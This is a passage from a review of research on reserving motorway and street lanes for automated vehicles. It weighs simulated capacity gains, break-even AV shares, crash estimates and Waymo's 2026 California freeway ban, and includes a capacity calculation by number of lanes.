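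Ivanchev and colleagues' model kept the number of trips fixed, assumed that drivers knew all the traffic in advance, and spread the traffic evenly over the hour from 7:30 to 8:30, which leaves out the short surges that cause many real jams. They did vary the headway, which other researchers usually fix. With every vehicle automated, a headway of 1 second cut the average travel time by 20%. Halving the headway to 0.5 seconds increased the reduction only to 26%, because extra capacity saves little time once most roads flow freely.

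### A city where people can move house

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Placement of dedicated lanes for autonomous vehicles*, modelled a round city whose residents all work in the centre. Ten roads lead to the centre, each with four lanes, one of which can become a reserved lane over part of its length. The model searches for the stretch of lane that saves the most travel time in total:

| AV share | Best stretch to reserve | All travel time | Automated vehicles | Other drivers |
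|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | – | – | – |
| 40% | 7.7 to 12.5 km from the centre | −1.2% | −8.7% | +5.7% |
| 60% | 3.0 to 7.3 km from the centre | −5.0% | −9.9% | +6.8% |
| 80% | None | – | – | – |

At 20%, reserving a lane anywhere lengthened total travel time, and at 80% it made no difference.

The gain in the middle of the range arises because a nearly full reserved lane holds more vehicles than any other lane, so slightly lighter traffic there helps more people than slightly heavier traffic harms elsewhere. Total travel time can therefore fall even though the road's capacity does not rise. Capacity stays the same because Dong and colleagues, like Ivanchev and colleagues, give automated vehicles the same headway behind any vehicle. With the headways from the Singapore study, the effect is very small. On a three-lane road, the formula of Dong and colleagues then gives a gain only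 at AV shares between about 42% and 47%, and it removes at most 3% of the congestion delay.

The paper's own assumptions are much more generous, with automated vehicles reacting in 0.1 seconds, people reacting in 1 second, and cars four metres long. At the model's top speed of 50 km/h, a lane then carries about 2,800 human-driven vehicles per hour or about 9,300 automated ones. With these inputs, the paper's formula also implies that a reserved lane changes nothing once automated vehicles exceed about 53% of traffic, yet the largest gain appears at 60%. These problems make the size of the findings less trustworthy than their direction.

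When Dong and colleagues shortened the automated vehicles' reaction time, a reserved lane helped over a narrower range of AV shares. Automated vehicles that follow closely also improve traffic in the ordinary lanes, so a separate lane adds less.

When the model let people move house, residents without automated vehicles moved closer to the centre to escape the slower roads, and at a share of 40% their rents rose by 2.3%. The best length of road to reserve fell from 4.8 km to 3 km. Social welfare, which combines residents' well-being and rents minus the cost of the lane, rose by only 0.08%. The city must pay for the lane now, and slightly different assumptions could easily erase that gain.

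### Traffic lights and roundabouts

Traffic lights limit a street's throughput even with a reserved lane, since vehicles in every lane have to stop at red. Gutesa (2020), in *Impact and Implementation of Reserved Lanes for Automated Driving*, simulated two stretches of US Route 1 in New Jersey, one with three lanes in each direction and the other with three one way and four the other. A central computer advised each automated vehicle on its speed to reduce stops at the lights. Drivers turning left used a ramp on the right, which kept them out of the reserved lane on the left.

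In moderate traffic, the reserved lane helped somewhat. When 30% of vehicles were automated, total travel time fell by 2.1% without a reserved lane. With one, it fell by 3.5% on one stretch and 5.1% on the other. Gutesa's summary gives savings of up to 19.4%, but nearly all of that comes from the speed advice. When every vehicle was automated, the saving was the same with or without reserved lanes. Gutesa recommends reserving a first lane when 10% of vehicles are automated in one passage, but when 30% are in another. The higher figure fits the results better, since the saving was about half a percent when fewer than 20% of vehicles were automated.

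The reserved lane worked best when the street had spare capacity, and its advantage disappeared in heavy traffic. At AV shares between 60% and 90%, travel time on the first stretch fell by 5.9% to 7.4% with reserved lanes and by 5.7% to 7.8% without them. Below 60%, the two layouts hardly differed. The remaining lanes were already so full that taking one away from other traffic cancelled what the automated vehicles gained.

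Little evidence exists for roundabouts beyond a simulation by Nickkar and Lee. Each of its four approach roads had two lanes, and in half of the 66 cases the left lane was reserved for automated vehicles. These vehicles had no data link and reacted in 0.1 seconds, compared with 0.8 for human drivers. When automated vehicles made up 25% of traffic, reserving the lane made the roundabout noticeably worse, especially when most of the traffic came from one direction. At 75%, the roundabout performed slightly better with the reserved lane, but the improvement was not significant. Nickkar and Lee kept total traffic below the level at which queues grow without end, and a reserved lane seems unlikely to do better in heavier traffic.

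### Why break-even shares run from 15% to 50%

Razmi Rad and colleagues collected reported estimates of the AV share at which a reserved lane begins to help traffic rather than harm it. The estimates range from 15% to 50%. They are not comparable, so the middle of the range would not be a reliable guide for a road authority.

| Study | Lanes | Headway between automated vehicles | Effect of one reserved lane |
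|---|---|---|---|
| van Arem and colleagues, 2006 | 4, narrowing to 3 | 0.5 s | Worse below 40%, steadier above 60% |
| Vander Laan and Sadabadi, 2017 | 4 | 0.3 to 0.7 s | Best at 30% to 50%, then worse |
| Ivanchev and colleagues | About 3 on average | 1 s | Average trip never shorter; little difference above 40% to 50% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 4 | 0.6 s, bumper to bumper | More throughput from 50% |
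| *Dedicated lanes for connected and automated vehicles* | 3 | Several | Less delay from 34% to 37% |
| Dong and colleagues | 4 | About 0.4 s | Less travel time at 40% and 60%, none at 20% or 80% |

Some of the spread arises because studies use "break-even" differently. The 50% the review takes from Ivanchev and colleagues is the share of automated vehicles at which the reserved lane is full and stops doing harm, but no benefit follows. For Vander Laan and Sadabadi, 50% is the best share under their shortest headway, so the lane must start to help well below that. Xiao and colleagues (2019) compared the reserved lane with an existing carpool lane rather than an open lane, and found the two about equal at 30%. The carpool lane already excluded most drivers, so reserving it for automated vehicles took less away from other traffic.

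Throughput, total delay, average travel time and evenness of speed do not all improve at the same share of automated vehicles. A lane can carry more vehicles without making the average trip faster, as in Singapore.

Roads with more lanes break even at a lower share of automated vehicles (AVs), because one lane is a smaller part of the road. If every lane carries equal traffic, the break-even share is 33% on a three-lane road and 25% on a four-lane road. Zhong and colleagues, however, found 50% on a four-lane road. They compared the reserved lane with mixed traffic at the same AV share, which is harder to improve on than today's traffic because the AVs already shorten some headways. This is the right comparison, because AVs will still use the ordinary lanes if no lane is reserved for them.

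How much dedicated lanes improve traffic in simulations depends on the headways that researchers assume. Ghiasi and colleagues, cited by Razmi Rad and colleagues, reviewed these headways and found values from 0.3 to 2.0 seconds between two automated vehicles, and from 0.5 to 2.6 seconds for an automated vehicle behind a human driver. The shorter the headway behind a human driver, the higher the share of automated vehicles needed before a reserved lane is beneficial.

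Mu and colleagues simulated mixed traffic with a cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) system that can use data from a connected car further ahead when the car directly in front has no radio, and can change lanes to find a connected leader. Compared with existing systems, up to 24% more cars drove in platoons, and fuel use fell by up to 7%. Traffic benefited even when only 10% of vehicles were connected, a share at which a reserved lane would be mostly empty. If such systems spread, the break-even share for a reserved lane will rise.

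The rules for using the lane can also change the AV share at which it improves traffic. Yang and colleagues (2019), who gave the lowest estimate, found that flow began to improve at an AV share of 15–20% where cars could enter the lane at any point, and at 30–35% where they could enter only at marked places. Talebpour and colleagues (2017) found that optional use works better than mandatory use, because automated vehicles that must reach the lane cause shock waves as they cross the others. Carpools can also help fill the lane while there are too few automated vehicles to do so. *Highway Managed Lane Usage and Tolling for Mixed Traffic Flows* (2024) simulated such a shared lane and found that average travel time fell by about 20 seconds for each additional 10% of carpools that became connected and automated.

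A planner might reasonably wait until automated vehicles make up at least 30% of traffic before studying whether to reserve one lane of three or four for them. On a busy road, a gain seems plausible at a share of 40% to 50%. Lower figures depend on light traffic, easy access or a lane that was already closed to most drivers.

### What simulations cannot show

Agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it seems because many of them use the same tools. Zhong and colleagues, Gutesa and the Alabama study all used Vissim, so a flaw in how it represents lane changes would affect all three. The rules for simulated human drivers come from ordinary traffic. Zhong and colleagues used settings fitted to data recorded on Interstate 66 in northern Virginia before connected and automated vehicles were on the road there, and they note that these settings may not suit other drivers or places.

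People may also drive differently around automated vehicles. Most of the models hold human behaviour constant, but *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, reports that people's following distance near ramps depends on the share of trucks that are automated. If drivers leave less room, a simulation with fixed human headways understates flow in the ordinary lanes and probably overstates their safety.

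The simulated automated vehicles are close to perfect. In the simulations by Zhong and colleagues, sensors make no errors and no car ever hands control back to its driver. A real driver who takes over from a Level 3 system needs time to understand the traffic, and may react slowly just where the reserved lane ends. It is also uncertain whether people will accept a gap of 0.6 seconds at motorway speed, though drivers in the CACC field tests often chose it. Mu and colleagues point to a more basic difficulty. A connected car has to work out which of the vehicles sending it data is the one in front. Satellite positioning in ordinary cars can be wrong by one to four metres, enough to mistake a car in the next lane for the one in front, but most simulations assume that the car identifies it instantly and correctly.

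The models leave out larger responses to a dedicated lane. Ivanchev and colleagues replaced human-driven cars with automated ones and kept the total constant, so their Singapore simulation excluded any extra journeys that a faster expressway might attract. Most of the other researchers likewise set the AV share themselves, although a reserved lane might speed up adoption. Faster adoption would fill the lane sooner, while extra journeys would use up some of the time it saved. Simulations with fixed demand and a fixed AV share cannot show which effect would be larger.

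## Would separating automated vehicles from human drivers prevent crashes?

Supporters also expect dedicated lanes to prevent crashes, and this benefit does not depend on short headways. Researchers have had almost no crash records from such lanes, so most of the evidence comes from computer simulations and driving-simulator experiments.

### How separation could prevent crashes

People take longer to react than automated vehicles, and some automated vehicles follow more closely or brake harder than people expect. Sha, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Network-wide safety impacts of dedicated lanes for connected and autonomous vehicles*, think this mismatch may explain many of the near misses in their simulations of mixed traffic. A dedicated lane would prevent most of these encounters. Vehicles in that lane would probably also drive at more uniform speeds and have less reason to brake hard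 or change lanes.

A dedicated lane would also simplify driving for automated vehicles, which would rarely have to predict what a person will do. The road authority could equip the lane to support them. Razmi Rad and colleagues cite a scale with five levels of such support. At the lowest level, the road offers automated vehicles no special support. At the middle level, it supplies all relevant information in digital form, and at the highest, it senses the traffic and helps the vehicles coordinate.

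Sha and colleagues also cite a well-known figure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that driver error is a factor in 94% of crashes. This supports replacing human drivers with machines that make fewer errors. It is a much weaker reason for a separate lane, because the people who used to drive in that lane will still be on the road, making errors in the next lane.

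Rear-end crashes, like a lane's capacity, depend partly on which kind of vehicle follows which. Separation replaces two mixed pairs with a pair of human drivers and a pair of automated vehicles, so it prevents rear-end crashes only if the new pairs are together less dangerous than the mixed ones. They may not be. Hu and colleagues found that Waymo's cars amplify the speed changes of the car ahead less often than people do, so a person may be safer behind a Waymo car than behind another person.

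If mixed pairs are the dangerous ones, a dedicated lane should help most when about half the traffic is automated, because half of all pairs are then mixed if the vehicles are in random order. At an AV share of 20%, only 32% of pairs are mixed, and 64% consist of two human drivers, which the lane cannot make safer. At 80%, 32% of pairs are again mixed, and most of the others consist of two automated vehicles.

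### From near misses to estimated crashes

Traffic simulations cannot be used to count crashes, because their vehicles follow rules meant to keep them from colliding. Researchers instead count near misses, called traffic conflicts. They usually identify them by time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car that is 15 metres behind another and 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

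Sha and colleagues used the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model, an FHWA program that reads the path of every simulated vehicle. By default, it records a conflict when the time to collision is 1.5 seconds or less and the second vehicle reaches a spot within 5 seconds of the first one leaving it.

A vehicle following closely has a short time to collision as soon as the one in front brakes, even if the follower responds almost at once. Sha and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold for counting a conflict to 1 second for a first generation of automated vehicles and to 0.5 seconds for a more capable second generation. This is reasonable, but it means that the number of conflicts would fall as the AV share rose even if every vehicle drove as before. For example, a near miss at 0.8 seconds counts as a conflict if a person is driving but not if a second-generation vehicle is.

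To turn conflicts into crashes, Sha and colleagues used a method that Tarko proposed in 2018, which treats a crash as a near miss in which the evasive action came too late. Let *s* be the threshold and *x* the amount by which the shortest time to collision fell below it. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a conflict that came down to 0.5 seconds has an *x* of 1 second, and *x* equals *s* when the vehicles touch. Tarko assumes that *x* follows a Lomax distribution, in which large values are rare but do occur:

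Share of conflicts that exceed *x* = (1 + *x* / *s*)^(−*k*)

Setting *x* equal to *s* gives the chance that a conflict ends in a crash, which is 2^(−*k*). The expected number of crashes is therefore

Crashes = *n* × 2^(−*k*)

where *n* is the number of conflicts and *k* is a number that the researchers estimate from the spread of times to collision in the simulation. If *k* is 10, about 17 of every 1,000 conflicts get at least halfway from the threshold to a collision, and about one becomes a crash.

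Because *k* is an exponent, a small error in it can change the estimate greatly. If its true value is 9 instead of 10, the estimate doubles. The closest calls influence *k* the most, and simulations are least reliable for them. Sha and colleagues found many conflicts with a time to collision of 0.1 seconds or zero. Some were probably false alarms, for example when congestion stopped a vehicle partway through a lane change. They deleted every conflict at or below 0.1 seconds. This is defensible, but if any of the deleted conflicts were genuine, they were the ones most like crashes.

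The length of the simulation's time step also affected the results. In traffic without automated vehicles, steps of 0.1 seconds produced a great many conflicts at the shortest times to collision. With steps of 0.4 seconds, most conflicts had a time to collision of around 1.4 seconds. Results that depend so much on a technical setting cannot support a precise estimate of crashes. Comparisons between two road layouts in the same simulation are more reliable, because the errors probably affect both similarly.

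Simulated human drivers also never fall asleep or look at a phone, so the baseline crash estimate omits the crashes that automation would most obviously prevent. The method may therefore understate how much automated vehicles themselves improve safety. The lower thresholds have the opposite effect, and nobody can tell which error is larger without real crash data.

### The Manchester simulation

Sha and colleagues did their study for LEVITATE, a European Union project on how automated vehicles will affect society. They used the local transport authority's traffic model of 13 km² of suburban Manchester, with about 25,000 vehicle trips between 5 and 6 pm. The area includes a motorway, the M602, and a main road, the A6, with two or three lanes. The Level 5 automated vehicles shared the dedicated lane with public transport and had to use it wherever their route allowed.

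In Britain the inner lane is the one on the left, next to the edge of the road, where slower traffic drives and where vehicles join and leave. Sha and colleagues tried it as the dedicated lane on both roads. They tried the outer lane, which British drivers use for overtaking, only on the A6. Sha, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Safety impact of dedicated lanes for connected and autonomous vehicles*, an earlier conference paper on the same work, give the conflicts for each layout. The figures below add up the three types of conflict in that paper, per kilometre driven, with all-human traffic set to 100:

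| Dedicated lane | AV share 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 84 | 62 | 42 |
| Motorway, inner lane | 99 | 86 | 68 | 47 |
| Motorway and main road, inner lane | 105 | 85 | 66 | 44 |
| Main road, inner lane | 85 | 72 | 55 | 42 |
| Main road, outer lane | 105 | 79 | 64 | 42 |

In the 2024 paper, conflicts fall by 58% at an AV share of 80% with no dedicated lane, as much as in the best layout with one. The paper's summary attributes the 53% to 58% reduction at that share to dedicated lanes, but the whole reduction comes from having more automated vehicles, or from the lower thresholds that apply to them.

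The thresholds may also explain some of the fall at shares of 20% and 40%, when all the automated cars are first-generation. Those cars react in 0.9 seconds, compared with 0.8 for the simulated human drivers, although they can brake harder in an emergency.

When 20% of vehicles were automated, three of the four layouts with a dedicated lane produced more conflicts than mixed traffic, and two produced more than traffic with no automated vehicles. Human drivers were the majority but had fewer lanes, and conflicts between them increased. Conflicts between human drivers and automated vehicles also increased, mainly those in which the human driver was following. Sha and colleagues attributed this to more complicated merging and leaving near the dedicated lane.

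At low shares of automated vehicles, only dedicating the inner lane of the A6 reduced conflicts. There were 14% fewer conflicts than in mixed traffic when 40% of vehicles were automated and 11% fewer at 60%, but the advantage was gone by 80%. This fits the idea that separation helps most when automated and human-driven vehicles are about equally common.

The estimated crashes tell a similar story. The 2024 paper gives the change in crashes per kilometre driven, compared with mixed traffic at the same AV share:

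| Dedicated lane | AV share 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, inner lane | +5% | +9% | +4% | +18% |
| Motorway and main road, inner lane | +5% | +3% | −3% | +11% |
| Main road, inner lane | −5% | −5% | −12% | −3% |
| Main road, outer lane | +3% | −3% | −5% | −1% |

The largest reduction in crashes from adding a dedicated lane was 12%, on the A6 at an AV share of 60%. Even there, about three quarters of the total improvement came from the vehicles rather than the lane. In the conference paper's figures, crashes fell from 100 to 73 without a dedicated lane and to 64 with one. At high AV shares, conflicts fell further than crashes in every layout, and Sha and colleagues warn that studies which count only conflicts may overstate the safety benefit.

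A dedicated lane raised estimated crashes at every AV share on the motorway, where most proposals would put one. Sha and colleagues point to the higher speeds there and to crowding. Mandatory use probably explains much of the 18% increase at the highest share, since four cars in five had to use one lane while the others were half empty. Choosing the inner lane may also have added crashes, because every vehicle joining or leaving the motorway had to cross it. A dedicated lane on the far side would avoid that problem, but automated vehicles would have to cross all the other lanes to reach it.

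### Simulations of platoons on expressways

Other researchers have found more benefit on fast roads. Sha and colleagues summarise a 2018 study by Rahman and Abdel-Aty, who simulated a congested expressway in Florida with 17 weaving segments, short stretches where vehicles joining the road cross the paths of vehicles leaving it. They compared ordinary traffic with platoons of connected vehicles in all lanes and with platoons in a managed lane only. They used five measures of safety:

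- how much speeds varied
- how long vehicles spent below a set time to collision
- the same, but with more weight for the shortest times to collision
- how long vehicles spent at risk of a rear-end crash
- the risk of a sideswipe

Platoons improved safety in both layouts, and those in the managed lane did significantly better than those in all lanes on all five measures. This is the best simulated evidence that the lane makes a difference, because only the platoons' position differed between the layouts. The five measures are not independent, however, because they come from the same simulated vehicles and three of them describe the risk of hitting the vehicle in front. Platoons that follow a smooth braking rule will score well on those three by design. In Manchester, Sha and colleagues represented connection mainly through shorter reaction times and gaps, which may partly explain why a dedicated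 lane improved safety so much less there.

Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2020) studied about 14 km of managed lanes with variable tolls in Miami-Dade County. They found no significant improvement when 10% or fewer of the vehicles were connected. They recommended a share of 10% to 30% if connected vehicles could use only the managed lanes, and found that the best share was between 70% and 100% if they could use every lane. The 10% to 30% range is low compared with the Manchester results, probably because the managed lanes already excluded many drivers.

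Sha and colleagues describe two more studies in which the safety benefit depended on the number of dedicated lanes or on how vehicles overtook. Chai and colleagues (2020) simulated 7 km of the Ninghu Freeway in China and found that one dedicated lane improved safety in light traffic, but that two were needed in heavy traffic, which few roads can spare. Jantarathaneewat (2019) studied how vehicles in a dedicated lane should overtake. Letting them pass in the ordinary lane raised the accident rate there. Adding a short passing lane gave the lowest accident rates, at least in busy traffic with many heavy vehicles.

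### Human drivers beside a lane of platoons

Drivers may follow the car ahead more closely when they travel beside a platoon, a line of closely spaced cars. Gouy and colleagues observed this in a driving simulator in 2014, according to Razmi Rad and colleagues.

Following closely is more dangerous for people than for connected vehicles, which receive the braking signal by radio. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision only if its time gap is at least as long as its driver's reaction time. Sha and colleagues put the average human reaction time at about 1.5 seconds. At 100 km/h, an average driver with a one-second gap is 28 metres behind the car in front and travels 42 metres before starting to brake. Such gaps usually don't lead to crashes because hard braking is rare and drivers can often see trouble further ahead.

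In 2021 Razmi Rad and colleagues tested 51 people in a simulator of a three-lane motorway, comparing ordinary traffic, traffic with automated vehicles mixed in, and traffic with platoons in a dedicated lane. Mixing in automated vehicles did not significantly change how people drove. When the platoons had their own lane, people in the middle lane next to them followed the car ahead more closely. This result counts against separation. One plausible reason for the closer following is that drivers notice platoons more when they all travel in one lane.

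The type of separation between lanes seems to affect how closely people follow the car ahead. Schoenmakers, Yang and Farah (2021) had 34 licensed drivers aged 20 to 30 each drive beside several designs of dedicated lane. The drivers kept a much shorter headway beside a lane that platoons could enter at any point than beside one with a few fixed entrances. Razmi Rad and colleagues, citing earlier work by the same group, expect physical separation to make drivers less likely to copy the platoons' short headways. Barriers also create problems, especially at the entrances.

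These three experiments took place in simulators, where drivers risked no injury, and the one that compared designs used only young drivers. They show that people can adopt shorter headways from traffic in the next lane, but not how many crashes would result. Razmi Rad and colleagues note that it is still unclear why drivers make this change and how dangerous it is.

In a small field test by Zhao and colleagues (2020), drivers who trusted automation more followed a car more closely when they knew it was automated. If trust grows with experience, drivers may leave even less room than the participants did. They might also get used to platoons and stop noticing them.

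A dedicated lane would reduce a similar risk in mixed traffic. Soni and colleagues (2022) found on real roads that people accept smaller gaps in front of an approaching automated vehicle than in front of a human driver. Alhuraish and colleagues found much the same when people cut in ahead of Waymo's cars. A lane without human drivers would prevent most of these manoeuvres, but planners have to weigh that benefit against closer following in the next lane. No experiment has yet measured both effects.

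### The record of driverless cars in mixed traffic

Driverless cars now have a crash record from driving among humans on public roads. Waymo reports that its cars, over the distance they have driven with no one at the wheel, have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

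If the same figures hold on motorways, nearly all the benefit would come from replacing the human driver, and a dedicated lane would add little. Over a distance in which human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have 18, and the lane could prevent only some of those. In the Manchester simulation, too, most of the improvement came from the vehicles and little from the lane.

The figures may not hold on motorways, however. Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Walford (2026), in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, and has suspended them twice since. Most of its record therefore comes from city streets, where speeds are lower and many crashes involve junctions or pedestrians. The crashes that a motorway lane might prevent are a small part of that record.

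### California's order against Waymo

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways because they kept entering active construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reported that the department's spokesperson called the cars' operation on freeways an "imminent hazard to public safety".

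Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one case on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix in which a car drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month. In June it recalled 3,871 of its driving systems, a number NHTSA confirmed in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

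Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides in late July, according to Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. But on 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. Waymo said that the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

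The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides elsewhere. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars still carry passengers on city streets, and it continues to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. The California department first wants proof that the driverless cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has set no date for lifting the restriction, and there was no news of a return to California's freeways by early December 2026.

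### Would a dedicated lane have kept the cars out?

Waymo said in its recall report, quoted in The Washington Times, that the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zones or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A dedicated lane would not have fixed the first problem, because road crews have to repair that lane too, and a car that misreads cones in an ordinary lane will misread them there.

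Separation might have helped with the other cause if the hazards the cars were avoiding were mostly human drivers who cut in or braked. A separate lane would still have had debris and broken-down vehicles, and the software would still have had the wrong priorities.

The six Phoenix incidents began at closed ramps. A dedicated lane on the far side of the road would not have prevented them, because automated vehicles would still have used the same ramps as everyone else to reach it. Only separate ramps could have done so, at a much higher cost. The traffic break on Interstate 280 does not support separation either. Police would have to slow the dedicated lane as well, which would be harder if many of the vehicles in it did not recognise the manoeuvre.

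A road authority could also have helped by telling automated vehicles by radio which lanes and ramps were closed, which corresponds to the middle level of the support scale that Razmi Rad and colleagues cite. This doesn't require a dedicated lane, because the authority could send the same message to automated vehicles in ordinary lanes. A lane behind a barrier does have one advantage, since workers can physically shut its few entrances before they start work.

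The conflict program that Sha and colleagues used in their simulations detects only near misses between vehicles, not those involving people on foot. It would not count a car that drove between cones towards a road crew unless the car also came close to another vehicle. A simulated dedicated lane could therefore look very safe even if its vehicles repeatedly made the mistake that led California to act.

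Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on one day in May, and three entered the same closure in November. Human drivers misread signs too, but they differ from one another, and a driver who sees the car ahead make a mistake may still avoid it. In a dedicated lane used by one or two makes of vehicle, a whole line of cars could follow the first one into a construction zone. Mixing automated cars with human drivers would put fewer cars with the same fault one behind another.

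## Why does reserving a lane cost more on a road with few lanes?

A road authority can reserve a whole lane or none. On a road with four lanes in each direction, one lane is a quarter of the space for traffic going that way, and on a road with two it is half. Where there is only one lane each way, reserving it would close that direction to everyone else.

While automated vehicles are few, they need much less than a lane. In the example used so far, two connected automated vehicles keep 0.9 seconds apart and every other pair keeps 1.8. Automated vehicles in their own lane therefore take up half as much lane time as human drivers do. If *p* is the AV share, their part of all the lane time that the traffic takes up is

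0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 1.8(1 − *p*)) = *p* / (2 − *p*)

Automated vehicles need about 5% of the road when they make up 10% of traffic, 18% when they make up 30%, and 33% when they make up 50%. But the least an authority can reserve is one lane, which is 25% of a four-lane carriageway and 50% of a two-lane one. Human drivers lose any space in that lane that the automated vehicles don't use.

### The calculation by number of lanes

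Suppose a carriageway has *n* lanes, one of them reserved, and all automated vehicles must use that lane. They make up a fixed share *p* of the total flow *Q*, however heavy the traffic becomes. The reserved lane receives *pQ* vehicles per hour and can carry 4,000, so *Q* cannot exceed 4,000 / *p*. The (1 − *p*)*Q* human drivers use the other *n* − 1 lanes, which carry 2,000 each, so *Q* also cannot exceed 2,000(*n* − 1) / (1 − *p*). The road's capacity is the smaller of these two limits.

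If all lanes stay open to everyone, each follows the formula for a mixed lane in random order, and the carriageway carries

*C* = 2,000*n* / (1 − 0.5*p*²)

At low AV shares, the human drivers' lanes fill first. The break-even share is the one at which 2,000(*n* − 1) / (1 − *p*) equals this mixed capacity. Multiplying out gives

0.5(*n* − 1)*p*² − *np* + 1 = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is

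*p* = (*n* − √(*n*² − 2*n* + 2)) / (*n* − 1)

When the automated share *p* is high, the reserved lane fills first, and the automated vehicles that do not fit are not allowed in the other lanes. On a road with *n* lanes, reserving one stops helping when the road's capacity with the reserved lane, 4,000 / *p*, falls to its capacity with mixed traffic, at *p*² + *np* − 2 = 0.

| | 2 lanes | 3 lanes | 4 lanes |
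|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at a 10% AV share, all lanes mixed | 4,020 | 6,030 | 8,040 |
| Capacity at a 10% AV share, one lane reserved | 2,220 | 4,440 | 6,670 |
| Capacity lost at a 10% AV share | 45% | 26% | 17% |
| Break-even share | 59% | 38% | 28% |
| AV share at which the gain is largest | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| Largest gain | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| AV share above which the reserved lane is too full to help | 73% | 56% | 45% |

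On the two-lane road, when 10% of vehicles are automated, the other 90% have to fit into one lane. That lane is full when the whole road carries 2,220 vehicles per hour. The reserved lane then carries 220, about a twentieth of its capacity. On the four-lane road the reserved lane is nearly as empty, but human drivers still have three lanes.

The largest gain hardly depends on the number of lanes, but a road authority has to wait longer for it on a road with fewer lanes. The gain peaks when automated vehicles need exactly one lane's worth of lane time. On a road with *n* lanes, this happens when *p* / (2 − *p*) = 1 / *n*, where *p* is the AV share, so the peak comes at *p* = 2 / (*n* + 1).

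A wide road also lets the authority reserve lanes in steps, whereas on a two-lane road the first step takes half the lanes. A 2016 model by Chen and colleagues, which Razmi Rad and colleagues summarise, recommends adding dedicated lanes gradually as the AV share grows, and not widely before it reaches 20%. Even on four lanes the steps are large. Reserving two lanes of four has the same effect on capacity as reserving one of two, so it increases capacity only from an AV share of 59%, and between 45% and 59% neither one nor two reserved lanes would beat mixed traffic under mandatory use. Zhong and colleagues' simulation of a four-lane road roughly fits this, since the layout with two reserved lanes caught up with the others only at 70%.

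### Optional use

If automated vehicles may also drive in the other lanes, the upper limit disappears. Once the reserved lane is full, the remaining automated vehicles use the ordinary lanes, and the road still carries more than it would with every lane mixed. This is because concentrating automated vehicles in one lane creates more pairs in which one follows another. For example, if two lanes carry equal traffic and 80% of the vehicles in each are automated, 64% of consecutive pairs consist of two automated vehicles. If one lane is 100% automated and the other 60%, such pairs make up 100% of the first lane and 36% of the second, an average of 68%.

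At an AV share of 80%, a reserved lane with optional use adds little capacity. A two-lane road carries about 5,880 vehicles per hour with both lanes mixed, 6,210 with a reserved lane and optional use, and 5,000 with mandatory use. On four lanes the figures are 11,760, 11,940 and 5,000. Mandatory use is therefore a serious mistake at high AV shares, especially on the wider road, where most of the capacity is in lanes that automated vehicles may not enter.

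Making the reserved lane optional for automated vehicles does not lower the break-even share. Below that share, only the ordinary lanes are full, so an automated vehicle that stays in them, perhaps because its exit is near, takes space that a human driver needs.

### Other assumptions about headway

If automated vehicles keep the same 1.8-second headway as human drivers, the reserved lane carries only 2,000 vehicles per hour, and the road carries the smaller of 2,000 / *p* and 2,000(*n* − 1) / (1 − *p*). This equals the 2,000*n* that the road carries with all lanes mixed only when the automated share *p* is 1 / *n*. At any other share, requiring automated vehicles to use the reserved lane leaves some of the road's capacity unused.

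If automated vehicles (AVs) keep one second behind any vehicle, as Ivanchev and colleagues assumed for Singapore, the reserved lane never helps overall and does harm until it is full. The lane fills at an AV share of 64% on a road with two lanes, 47% with three, 37.5% with four, 31% with five and 26.5% with six.

In an intermediate case, an automated vehicle follows a person more closely than people follow each other, but less closely than it follows another automated vehicle. Mohajerpoor and Ramezani (2019), in *Mixed flow of autonomous and human-driven vehicles*, assume a headway of 1.2 seconds for an automated vehicle behind a person. Their other headways are the same as in the example, 0.9 seconds for an automated vehicle behind another and 1.8 seconds for a human driver. With these values the average headway in a mixed lane is 1.8 − 0.6*p* − 0.3*p*², and the break-even share rises to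 64% on two lanes, 46% on three and 35% on four. On the two-lane road, a reserved lane with mandatory use then raises capacity only at AV shares between 64% and 69%, and by less than 6%.

| Assumption | 2 lanes | 3 lanes | 4 lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short headway only behind another automated vehicle | 59% | 38% | 28% |
| 1.2 seconds behind a human driver | 64% | 46% | 35% |
| One second behind any vehicle (no gain, but no more harm from this share) | 64% | 47% | 37.5% |
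| Human headways (breaks even at this share only) | 50% | 33% | 25% |

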